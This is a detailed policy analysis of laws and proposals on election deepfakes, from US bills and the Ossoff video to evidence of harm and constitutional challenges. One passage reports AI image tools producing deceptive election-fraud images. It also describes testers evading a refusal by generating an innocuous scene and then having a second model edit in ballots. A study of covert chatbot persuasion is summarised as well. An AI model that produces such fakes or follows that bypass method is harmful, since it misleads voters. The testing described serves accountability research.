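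The bill would ban a fake only if it appears authentic and either leads a reasonable person to believe that the candidate said or did something they didn't, or gives that person a fundamentally different impression than the original recording would. The ban would apply however far off the election was. News organizations could show the fake with a warning, and satire and parody would be exempt, though the bill defines neither.

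The candidate would enforce this ban by suing for damages or for an order to stop, and courts would have to prioritize requests for such orders. She would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The court could make the loser pay the winner's legal fees, which should discourage weak claims. A violation would also count as defamation per se, so in a defamation suit she generally wouldn't have to prove that the fake had hurt her reputation.

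This bill fits the New Hampshire call better than the FAIR Elections Act does. Under it, Biden could have sued Kramer for damages after the calls went out. Kramer has said he wanted to warn people about AI, so the case might have depended on whether he also meant to influence the election.

### Campaigns and other advertisers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 9922, would require labels on political ads and ban nothing. Representative Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. According to PRIA's *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026*, a summary of the bill, an ad would need a label if it contained images, audio or video that AI had created or materially altered, and if it did any one of the following:

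- expressly urged people to vote for or against a candidate;
- mentioned a candidate between 120 days before the primary and the general election;
- asked for contributions.

An audio ad would need a spoken statement of at least four seconds naming whoever paid for it. A video with sound would need that statement as well as written text at least as large as most of the other text. The U.S. Senate's *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024* (2024), an earlier version, words the spoken statement as the payer's name followed by "used artificial intelligence to generate the contents of this communication". The FEC could fine an advertiser up to $50,000 for each ad without a label, a small sum in a Senate race where campaigns spend tens of millions.

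The label would apply regardless of the advertiser's intent, even to harmless uses of AI. Jesse Jackson Jr., who ran for the House in Illinois, used AI to strengthen the voice of Bobby Rush, a former congressman whose vocal cords were damaged by throat cancer. His ad would probably have needed the same label as a forgery, unless the FEC treated the change as minor. Tani (2026), in *Senate Democrat's new bills would restrict AI-powered ads and paid influencers*, expects AI to become so common in editing software that separating human from AI work may be almost pointless. If so, nearly every ad would carry the label, and voters would learn little from it.

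The U.S. Senate's *AI Ads Act* (2026), S. 5135, avoids that problem because it would ban a kind of fraud whether or not AI is used. Senator Schiff introduced it on 27 July, and Representative Ro Khanna, another California Democrat, introduced the House version three days later. The bill would apply the existing ban on misrepresentation to everyone instead of only candidates and their staff. It would also cover false claims to act for a political committee, even an invented one, and remove the requirement that the false claim damage the candidate. *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office, presents these changes as recommendations that the FEC had made with support from both parties.

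| | FAIR Elections Act | Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | AI Transparency in Elections Act | AI Ads Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Anyone who distributes the fake | Anyone who distributes the fake | Whoever pays for the ad | Anyone who claims to act for a candidate, party or committee |
| What it covers | False voting information; fake election officials | Deceptive fakes of federal candidates | AI content in political ads | False claims of campaign authority |
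| Ban or label | Ban | Ban | Label | Ban |
| Time window | None | None | From 120 days before the primary, for ads that only mention a candidate | None |
| Intent | To stop people voting, or to harass officials | To influence an election or raise money | None needed | Fraud |
| Satire | No exception | Exempt | No apparent exception | No exception |
| News | Exempt with a warning | Exempt with a warning | Covers only political ads | No exception |
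| Who enforces it | US attorney general | The candidate | FEC | FEC |

Versions of these ideas have drawn support from both parties, but not from enough senators to pass. In July 2024 Senator Amy Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass earlier versions of the deepfake ban and the label bill without a vote (Congressional Record, *Unanimous Consent Request*, 2024). Senator Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, objected that the ban was overly broad. Labels may have better prospects in 2027. Morelle, the top Democrat on the House committee responsible for federal elections, told Axios that regulating AI in campaigns would "absolutely" be a priority for him (*Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads*).

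### Duties on developers

Developers could block all depictions of candidates. In 2024 OpenAI's image generator declined requests for pictures of real people, including candidates, but the company loosened that policy in 2025. A legal duty would be harder to drop, but it would also be hard to write. Thousands of people run for federal office, many have common names, and the model can't distinguish a forger from a cartoonist or the candidate's own staff. A rule that blocked every political voice would also block uses such as Jackson's restoration of Rush's voice.

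Provenance marking is easier to define, because it applies to all realistic output whatever the subject. The U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, would require it nationally. It covers images, audio and video that a reasonable person would take for real, when AI has materially changed their meaning. The company providing the AI system would have to:

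- put a visible or audible label in the content;
- attach a machine-readable mark with the system's name and version and the date;
- make sure that users and platforms can detect the content with an available tool, or supply one.

The FTC would enforce these duties. The bill has no compute threshold or minimum size for AI companies, so it would also cover small voice-cloning firms. House members have proposed related measures. *Gottheimer Announces Bipartisan Legislation to Require Labels on AI-Generated Content* (2026), from Representative Gottheimer's office, describes a bill that would require a label in the file's metadata, with technical rules from the FTC. H.R. 8893 would have NIST support standards for detecting and authenticating content, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 8893, Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act*.

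California's marking law, SB 942, took effect on 2 August 2026, seven months later than the legislature first planned. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. These companies must put a hidden mark in images, audio and video and offer a free tool that detects their own system's output. They must also give users the option of adding a visible label. A violation costs $5,000 a day. The Schatz bill is stricter because it would make the visible label compulsory.

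The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to put a machine-readable mark on their output, including text. Anyone who uses such a system professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though the duty is lighter for satire and art. These rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. A campaign in the EU that faked its opponent's voice would therefore have to disclose the fake, in addition to the AI company's duty to mark it.

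Federal rules could also require developers to make sure their chatbots answer questions about voting correctly, but none of these bills does. The FAIR Elections Act wouldn't apply to a chatbot that gave the wrong polling date by mistake, because the company didn't intend to stop anyone from voting. Guaranteeing correct answers would be difficult, since voting rules vary by state and change between elections. A duty to refer users to their state's official election site would be much easier to meet and to check. OpenAI did roughly this in 2024, when ChatGPT referred American users to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials.

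### Duties on platforms

The four election bills don't require platforms to look for fakes or take them down. A social network could be an "entity" that distributes a fake under H.R. 5272, but it would rarely both know the video was fake and intend it to influence an election. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour removal rule has no equivalent for political content. Such a rule would be risky because a campaign could use false complaints to remove a genuine but embarrassing video in the last two days before a vote.

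The Schatz bill would require less of platforms. Those with at least 10 million monthly American users, or more than $1.5 billion in annual revenue, would have to label any content that carried a machine-readable mark and leave the mark in place. They would also have to make a good-faith effort to counter the "liar's dividend", the benefit a dishonest person gets from dismissing a real recording as AI. From 1 January 2027, California will require large platforms to show users provenance information.

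Federal law forbids broadcasters to censor ads that candidates place themselves. In 2024 the FCC proposed requiring stations to announce when a political ad contains AI-generated material. Brendan Carr, who voted against the proposal, has chaired the agency since January 2025, so adoption looks unlikely.

### The Ossoff video under each bill

On 10 November 2025, the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman running for the Senate in Georgia, released a deepfake video of the Democratic incumbent, Jon Ossoff. The campaign had animated Ossoff's official portrait and written his lines. The fake Ossoff said he had just voted to keep the government shut down. He said of the harm to farmers, "I've only seen a farm on Instagram."

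Ossoff had opposed the deal to end the shutdown, but he never said those words. The Atlanta newspaper column *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one* (AJC, 2025) reports that the video carried a small AI disclaimer. On a phone, viewers could see it only by opening the video in full screen and tapping again to clear the caption covering it. WSB-TV, an Atlanta station, reported that the ad was legal.

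The FAIR Elections Act wouldn't have changed that, because the video gave no false information about how to vote and a senator isn't an election official.

H.R. 5272 would have given Ossoff a case. He was a federal candidate, and the Collins campaign openly described its AI videos as a way to reach voters, which would help prove intent. A friend of the columnist thought the video might be real. Collins could have pointed to the disclaimer and called the Instagram line satire. Ossoff could have answered that the disclaimer was nearly invisible and the opening line sounded like an ordinary statement from a senator. Because the bill required clear and convincing evidence and did not define satire, a judge could reasonably have ruled for either side.

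H.R. 9922 would probably not have covered the video because it was released too early. Georgia's primary was on 19 May 2026, so the 120-day window opened on 19 January, 70 days after the release. Before then, the campaign would have needed a label only if the video had expressly urged a vote or asked for money, and the reported lines do neither. If the campaign had paid to run the same video in February, the video would have needed large text throughout and a spoken statement, which viewers would have been much less likely to miss than the disclaimer the campaign used.

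The AI Ads Act would have changed little. Current law already covers Collins because he was a candidate, and the video was plainly damaging to Ossoff. It is unclear whether a campaign that fabricates an opponent's words on its own account is claiming to act on his behalf, and the bill leaves that part of the law unchanged.

The Schatz bill would have applied earlier, by requiring the AI company to put a label in the video before the campaign received it. X, where Collins posted the video, would then have had to identify it as AI-generated if the hidden mark was still there. The bill bans adding false provenance information, selling tools that remove labels, and distributing unlabeled content "for financial benefit". But a campaign that cropped out the label to win votes, without asking for donations, might not have broken any of those rules.

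After the video drew criticism, Ossoff's campaign promised not to use deepfakes of its opponents. Collins's campaign replied that it would keep using "all methods permissible under the law", according to AJC's *Ossoff pledges not to use deepfake campaign videos, while Collins digs in* (2025). The reply suggests that a clear federal ban would have influenced at least this campaign, which was identifiable and had a lawyer and a reputation to protect. Any of these bills would do less to deter an anonymous account abroad.

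## How much harm do election deepfakes do, and do the safeguards work?

American campaigns used far more AI in 2026 than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May 2026. By 4 September it had found at least 164, at a cost of just under $80 million (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). In October the count reached 220 ads and spending on them exceeded $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle (Xinhua, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?*, 2026).

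The project finds these ads through news stories, AI disclaimers and its staff's own viewing, so it misses subtle uses. But it also counts ads that used AI only for enhancement, which may not deceive anyone. As of late November, the newest release on the project's page *2026 Elections* (2026) was from 30 October, so the count leaves out the last days before the vote.

*More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) reports that most of the ads came from Republicans. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee made deepfakes of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, reciting things they had written. It defended the Talarico video by saying the words were his own, according to The Express Tribune (2026). An outside group, Citizens for Sanity, posted six AI ads mocking Talarico, including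 one that shows him calling Jesus "a radical feminist", PolitiFact reports. In Maine, a group backing one Republican candidate for governor ran an ad made entirely of deepfakes of another. Some Democrats used AI too, including a House candidate in New York who attacked Representative Elise Stefanik with an AI-generated video, according to Axios.

### How far the fakes spread

In 2024, the AI fakes that drew the most attention supported stories people were already telling. PolitiFact gives the example of AI images of animal abuse, which spread widely online after Donald Trump and JD Vance falsely claimed that Haitians in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets. A Knight First Amendment Institute essay that reviewed 78 election deepfakes from that year argues that AI lowers the cost of producing misinformation but not the cost of distributing it. *The Meme Is the Message* (2024), a study of AI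 images in the presidential campaign, found that their spread depended on people matching them to familiar jokes and themes.

A study of Canada's April 2025 election measured the spread more directly. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on images from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. It flagged 5.9% of the images as AI-made. In an earlier check, the detector had caught 78% of known fakes and wrongly flagged about 0.8% of real images, so the true share was probably closer to 6.6%.

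About half of the flagged images were harmless or unrelated to politics, and politically harmful ones received only 0.1% of all views on X. But realistic fakes that resembled news photographs, though less common, drew more views than most other political fakes. The study covered six days and did not include videos, phone calls or private messages, so it would have missed a Canadian version of the fake Biden call.

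### Changed votes

Deepfakes seem to hurt their targets about as much as older kinds of attack. *Deepfakes Fool Voters — But Not More Than Headlines or Audio* describes a study of 5,750 Americans that compared deepfake videos with similar misinformation in other formats. Fake videos of Senator Elizabeth Warren worsened people's views of her only slightly more than fake audio or fake news stories did, and no more than ordinary attack ads did (WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*). The researchers used older tools than campaigns had in 2026.

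More recent research is less reassuring. A Utah Valley University study found that deepfakes could sway opinion as effectively as real media, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which support for a politician fell even among viewers who suspected the video was fake, and fact-checks didn't fully restore it. These studies measured attitudes, and voters who like their party's candidate a little less may still vote for that candidate.

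### Suppressed turnout

The evidence is thinnest on turnout. The fake Biden call reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024), but there seems to be no published estimate of how many people didn't vote because of it.

States keep records of who voted, so a researcher with the list of numbers called could estimate the call's effect on turnout by comparing people who got it with similar people who didn't. If 5,000 people had received the call and about half of them normally voted, a two-point drop in turnout would show up in roughly four such studies out of five. The main difficulty would be finding a fair comparison group, because the caller didn't choose numbers at random.

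Keeping someone from voting is also the hardest harm to undo. A voter who believes a false story about a candidate may hear a correction before election day, but a voter who stays home because of a fake message cannot vote if she learns the truth after the polls close.

### False evidence of fraud

During California's June 2026 primary, someone used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting to support claims of fraud, Los Angeles County's registrar told the Washington Examiner. The Examiner also reports that election officials now worry more about fake evidence than about fake candidate ads. In Utah in 2025, an AI-generated image of false election results circulated before the polls closed (Route Fifty, *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns*, 2025).

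A related experiment suggests that such fakes could reduce trust in government. *False failures, real distrust* tested a deepfake of an infrastructure failure on about 300 people in the United States and 300 in Singapore. Americans who saw it distrusted their government more than those who didn't (average scores of 3.48 and 3.19). The difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary), and only just reached statistical significance. The deepfake had no effect in Singapore. A fake of ballot stuffing might do more harm because it would confirm what some viewers already suspect, but this experiment didn't test that.

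People can also spread election rumors without AI, and a deepfake rule wouldn't cover those. By 26 October, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had recorded 32 false claims about the midterms a total of 432 times on 12 platforms. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) notes that the tracker doesn't show how many of them involved AI.

### Real recordings dismissed as fake

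Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, thinks the main harm from AI media is that people can dismiss real recordings as fake (Axios, *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026). Trump similarly claimed in 2024 that real crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies were AI-generated. The Atlantic Council (2024) points out that he was denying evidence of his opponent's popularity rather than escaping blame.

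Warnings about deepfakes can add to this problem. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the second, participants watched a 60-second video in which a fictional official admitted taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, and others a deepfake with the same script. Before watching, they got no warning, a general warning that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this video was a deepfake.

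They then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The average ratings were:

| | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real video | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

People who saw a version with the confession obscured by noise gave an average rating of −0.29. The specific warning therefore removed a little over 60% of the deepfake's effect. The general warning reduced the deepfake's effect about as much, but it also made people believe the real video less and didn't help them tell the two videos apart.

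The specific warning convinced many more people that the deepfake was fake, but people who received it rated the official almost as guilty as those who received only the general warning did. Each group had fewer than 50 people. Because the official was fictional, some participants may have treated the video as a clue in a story. Voters who already know a candidate might react differently.

### Labels on real ads

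The specific warning in this experiment was clearer than most labels on political ads would be, because it appeared before the video and identified it as a deepfake. The American Prospect (2026) reports that the Talarico deepfake was labeled "AI Generated" in tiny print in a bottom corner, which many voters might miss. The label in the House's AI Transparency in Elections Act would be easier to notice, but it would state only that the advertiser had used AI, not that the candidate never spoke the words.

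Labels could also make unlabeled fakes more believable. Voters who get used to seeing labels on AI videos may assume that a video without one is real, which would benefit forgers who ignore the law. Clark and Lewandowsky didn't test for this effect. The objection is stronger against a law that only campaigns obey than against one that also covers AI companies and platforms.

These results support putting specific labels on known fakes, although a label does not fully undo the damage. They are evidence against general notices warning voters about AI.

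### Whether provenance marks survive

A provenance mark can be metadata stored with the picture or a watermark in the picture itself. A screenshot doesn't keep the original metadata, and some platforms remove metadata from uploaded pictures. A watermark can survive a screenshot, but cropping, compression or deliberate editing may damage it. How often marks survive therefore depends on the kind of mark and where people post the file, so a company's test on an untouched file is a poor guide to survival rates.

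A mark that survives is useful only if someone checks for it. California's marking law took effect in August, but *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that most of the chatbots it tested did not check for the marks. This failure is separate from losing the mark and is probably easier to fix.

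A voter sees a warning only if the AI company adds a mark, the mark survives, the platform detects it and the voter notices the label. If each step worked 80% of the time, voters would notice a warning on only about 41% of fakes. A picture without a mark may still be fake, because the forger may have removed the mark or used a tool that never added one.

### Whether AI tools refuse

In 2024, popular image tools, including Midjourney and ChatGPT Plus, produced election disinformation in 41% of tests, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories*. Later tests showed no general improvement.

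The Brennan Center tested popular chatbots and media tools between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that every tool the Center asked for deceptive election images, audio or video produced something convincing. The results included a depiction of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and an official-looking federal memo about millions of ineligible voters.

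The center tested six image generators again in October and found real improvement only at OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered requests for scenes of election fraud with cartoons (Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*). Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled.

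Some refusals were also easy to get around. When the testers asked the video company Runway's tool for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary mail. The testers then uploaded the picture to Gemini and asked it to replace the mail with ballots, which it did.

These requests were mostly about election fraud, and many of the scenes showed no real person, so a rule against depicting candidates wouldn't have blocked those scenes. Limits on depicting real people have also been loosening. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports that public figures used to be off-limits in AI video and that platforms are now normalizing such videos.

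Open-weight tools limit what refusals can achieve, because someone who runs an image generator on their own computer can often turn off its safeguards, including the watermark. The detector in the Canadian study had to be trained on images from both open and commercial tools. Setting up an open tool takes some effort, so refusals by the most popular services can still stop a casual user, but they would do little to stop a political consultant with a budget or a foreign intelligence service.

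### Misinformation in text

Chatbots handled text much better. All six that the Brennan Center tested refused to endorse false claims about the election, even when testers pressed them, though they made some factual errors. Claude, for example, rejected the idea that one bribed election worker could rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

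AI tools' answers to practical questions about voting have improved too. CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says* reported that they gave inaccurate election information more than half the time in early 2024. In late 2025, the error rates were 6.9% for Google's AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT, and by early 2026 both had fallen to zero (States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026)). The answers were still often incomplete and didn't always direct voters to their state's official website. The studies used different questions, so their figures don't measure the improvement exactly.

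Although one test found zero errors, another found that some chatbot answers were wrong or out of date. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on 151,872 answers from seven AI services about 63 close races. Accuracy differed between services and between English and Spanish. The questions also covered candidates, whose positions change more often than polling hours.

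People can also use chatbots to write propaganda. In October OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 made-up stories in real news outlets, according to Ahmed. A deepfake law wouldn't cover those stories, because they contained no fake recording.

### How well AI persuades

AI can be very persuasive in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On British policy questions, AI moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

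Most of AI's advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When AI had to match human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. The effect faded from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

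But people in that study had agreed to the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people during ordinary use. They gave 3,160 registered voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. For one group, it argued against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. A second group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation. A third group got no persuasion.

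Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point estimate has a 95% confidence interval of −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero, although a more sensitive three-question scale showed a small effect.

The covert arguments appeared rarely and did little to persuade the people who saw them. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added features to encourage economic topics. But low exposure explains only a small part of the gap between the covert and open conversations. On the three-question scale, adjusting for exposure raises the covert effect from 0.034 to 0.068 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. People whose earlier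 chats had offered the most openings for the subject got more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The covert effect may be smaller because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a full discussion. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

Elections come up even less often. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked for a voting recommendation.

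Even so, a one-point effect could matter in a close race. Suppose a million people vote, 400,000 of them use the same chatbot, and half of those users oppose the candidate it favors. If 1% of those opponents switched, the candidate would gain 2,000 votes and her rival would lose 2,000, changing the margin by 0.4 points. This example probably overstates the risk, because Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, and they expect smaller effects in a high-profile election.

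Neither study tested a deepfake, so neither shows how well a deepfake rule would work. A ban on fake recordings would not cover a chatbot that argues in text, whether openly or covertly. Deepfakes could still do harm despite the weak result for covert persuasion, because a fake video can appear in a voter's feed without her raising the subject, and it gives her false evidence instead of an argument. Like a chatbot's argument, though, a deepfake has to reach people before it can persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that persuasion fades over time, which suggests that timing matters, since the effect of a fake released three days before a vote needs to last only three days.

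### Is the danger overstated?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that AI did far less harm in 2024 than people had feared, and that deepfakes are unlikely to have a meaningful effect on election results. It would rather let other speakers rebut deepfakes than require labels. Research on older misinformation gives some support to its view of the harm. A study cited by Brookings found that 1% of Twitter users saw 80% of the fake news on the platform in 2016. If deepfakes are equally concentrated, and the people who see them are mostly committed partisans, they will change few votes.

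Others argue that average effects understate the danger. Claire Wardle, a communications scholar at Cornell, argues that changing even a few minds could tip a close election (AARP's *8 Things to Know About Election Disinformation in the Age of AI*). Little harm in 2024 is also weak evidence about later elections, because the tools have improved and campaigns use them more. Experts told PolitiFact that safeguards and legislation had limited the harm that year, which would be a reason to keep them.

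Both sides could be right about different elections. Suppose a candidate wins by 5,000 votes out of a million. A fake changed the result if it made just over 2,500 of her rival's supporters switch to her. If it reached 100,000 of those supporters, it had to persuade about 2.5% of them, which is plausible for a convincing fake in the last few days of the campaign. It would have had to persuade just over half if it reached only 5,000, which is implausible.

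Researchers therefore need to know how many voters in a particular state saw each fake, and when. Platforms have much of this information, and a law could require them to share it with researchers after an election. Researchers would also have to estimate how many viewers changed their minds. Ideally, they would show a fake to randomly chosen volunteers, tell them afterward that it was fake, and compare them with volunteers who never saw it. For a fake aimed at turnout, they could check public voting records. The Wesleyan count is a useful start, but spending on an ad doesn't show how many undecided voters saw it or what they did next.

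## Which of these rules would survive a constitutional challenge?

A court could block any of these rules, but whether it would depends mostly on what the rule makes people do. A requirement to test models would probably survive because it mainly regulates conduct. Most requirements to publish facts about a product would probably survive too. A ban on deceptive videos of candidates would probably fail, because the First Amendment protects political speech most strongly, even when it is false. The outcome is hardest to predict for a rule that stops companies from releasing a model without approval, because courts haven't settled whether a model counts as speech.

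### The tests courts use

The First Amendment limits laws that restrict speech and laws that force people to speak. Courts use three main tests:

- **Strict scrutiny** applies to most laws that target speech because of its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would work. Few laws pass.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to most rules on commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.
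- **The Zauderer test** is the lightest. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), Ohio had disciplined a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state can make a business add facts like these if they are uncontroversial and the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited the Zauderer test. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost abortions available through the state. The Court refused to apply the lighter test because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinic's own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. It also rejected a separate notice for unlicensed clinics as too burdensome, since a clinic with a billboard reading "Choose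 Life" would have had to add a 29-word statement from the state in as many as 13 languages.

A prior restraint stops speech before anyone hears it, instead of punishing the speaker afterward, and courts presume that it is unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a film censorship board, the Supreme Court allowed licensing only if the censor acts quickly, goes to court and proves there that the law doesn't protect the film.

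Companies can also invoke the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned pesticide test data that Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency, the Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto's rights depended on what it could reasonably expect when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 a statute had promised confidentiality, so publishing data from those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted after 1978, because it knew the agency might publish the data and submitted it anyway to get permission to sell pesticides. For the earlier data, Monsanto could seek compensation but couldn't block publication.

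Most of the recent rulings on AI laws are preliminary, meaning the judge decides only whether the challenger is likely to win and needs protection in the meantime. Overturning a whole law is also harder than stopping one application of it. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) describes how the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, narrowed an injunction against California's design code for children's websites for that reason. But the court left several provisions blocked because their terms were probably too vague, so vague wording can defeat a rule that would otherwise survive.

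### Bans on political deepfakes

The Supreme Court's main decision on lies is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a California water board member, had violated a federal statute by falsely claiming to hold the Medal of Honor. The Court struck the statute down 6–3. Four justices in the majority wrote that the First Amendment has no general exception for false statements, and that the government could instead expose impostors by publishing a list of medal winners. The other two, Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan, applied a less demanding test but warned that prosecutors could punish political lies selectively.

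*Alvarez* left in place the laws against fraud, perjury and defamation, which cover lies that cause a specific harm. It made general laws against political lies harder to defend. Federal appeals courts have since struck down an Ohio law on false campaign statements and a Minnesota law on false statements about ballot questions.

California's AB 2839, a ban aimed at altered media, let people sue anyone who knowingly or recklessly spread certain deceptive content about candidates or elections around voting time. It allowed satire only with a label. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) blocked nearly all of it. Judge John Mendez acknowledged that Kohls's videos contain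 false information, but he applied strict scrutiny and found that California had less restrictive options, including existing defamation law and answering false speech with true speech. The required label was also so large that it would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. In August 2025, Mendez ruled in a final decision that AB 2839 was unconstitutional.

In September 2026, another federal judge, Susan Watters, ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking a new deepfake law, according to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

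Defenders of these bans can answer that a deepfake is more like forgery than an ordinary lie, because it gives voters false evidence in a real person's voice. They can also cite Clark and Lewandowsky's finding that even a specific warning doesn't fully undo a deepfake's effect. But a challenger would cite the same experiment to show that a label gets most of the benefit while restricting less speech than a ban, which is a serious problem for the government under strict scrutiny.

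Minnesota's ban has lasted longer, though no appeals court has upheld it. The law makes it a crime to spread a realistic deepfake close to an election without the consent of the person shown, if the distributor knows or should know that it is fake and intends to hurt a candidate or influence the result. A state or local candidate who breaks the law can lose office. Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted his Harris video, challenged the ban.

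On 9 February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, ruled against both Kohls and Franson without deciding whether the ban is constitutional. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Colloton (2026) explained that Kohls couldn't sue because he labels his videos as parody, so a reasonable viewer wouldn't take them for real and the law doesn't cover them. Franson could sue, because she had shared the video from a post by Elon Musk that had no label, and there was evidence that a governor and a senator had found it realistic. But Franson, who had voted for the law, waited too long to get a preliminary injunction, more than sixteen months after the law passed.

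The same video was therefore lawful on Kohls's page and possibly criminal on Franson's. In a petition asking the full court to rehear the case, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), which represents both, objects that the word "parody" appeared in the video's title and not in the video. It argues that the law's definition depends on how realistic the video is and makes no exception for a title. If so, Kohls has reason to fear prosecution. The panel's reading makes the law narrower and easier to defend, but a satirist can lose the label's protection when someone else shares the video without it.

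The proposed federal ban, H.R. 5272, is narrower than California's in that it exempts unlabeled satire and sets a high standard of proof. But it applies all year and doesn't require proof that the fake harmed the candidate. Congress could make the ban much more likely to survive a challenge by requiring proof of that harm and proof that the distributor knew the video would deceive people. The ban would then closely resemble existing defamation law, and its main advantage would be speed. However, a fast court order against a video is a prior restraint, which makes it one of the bill's riskiest parts constitutionally.

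### Platforms and Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. It also overrides conflicting state laws, which is how challengers defeated California's other deepfake law, AB 2655. That law required large platforms to remove some election deepfakes and label others.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) holds that the law violates Section 230. According to a court filing posted by Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a legal group that represents the satire site the Babylon Bee, California then agreed not to enforce the law against online services. The court therefore didn't decide whether it also violates the First Amendment. The case went to the Ninth Circuit, where X Corp. (2026),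 which owns the social network X, and the trade group NetChoice (2026) filed briefs in March defending the district court's reading of Section 230.

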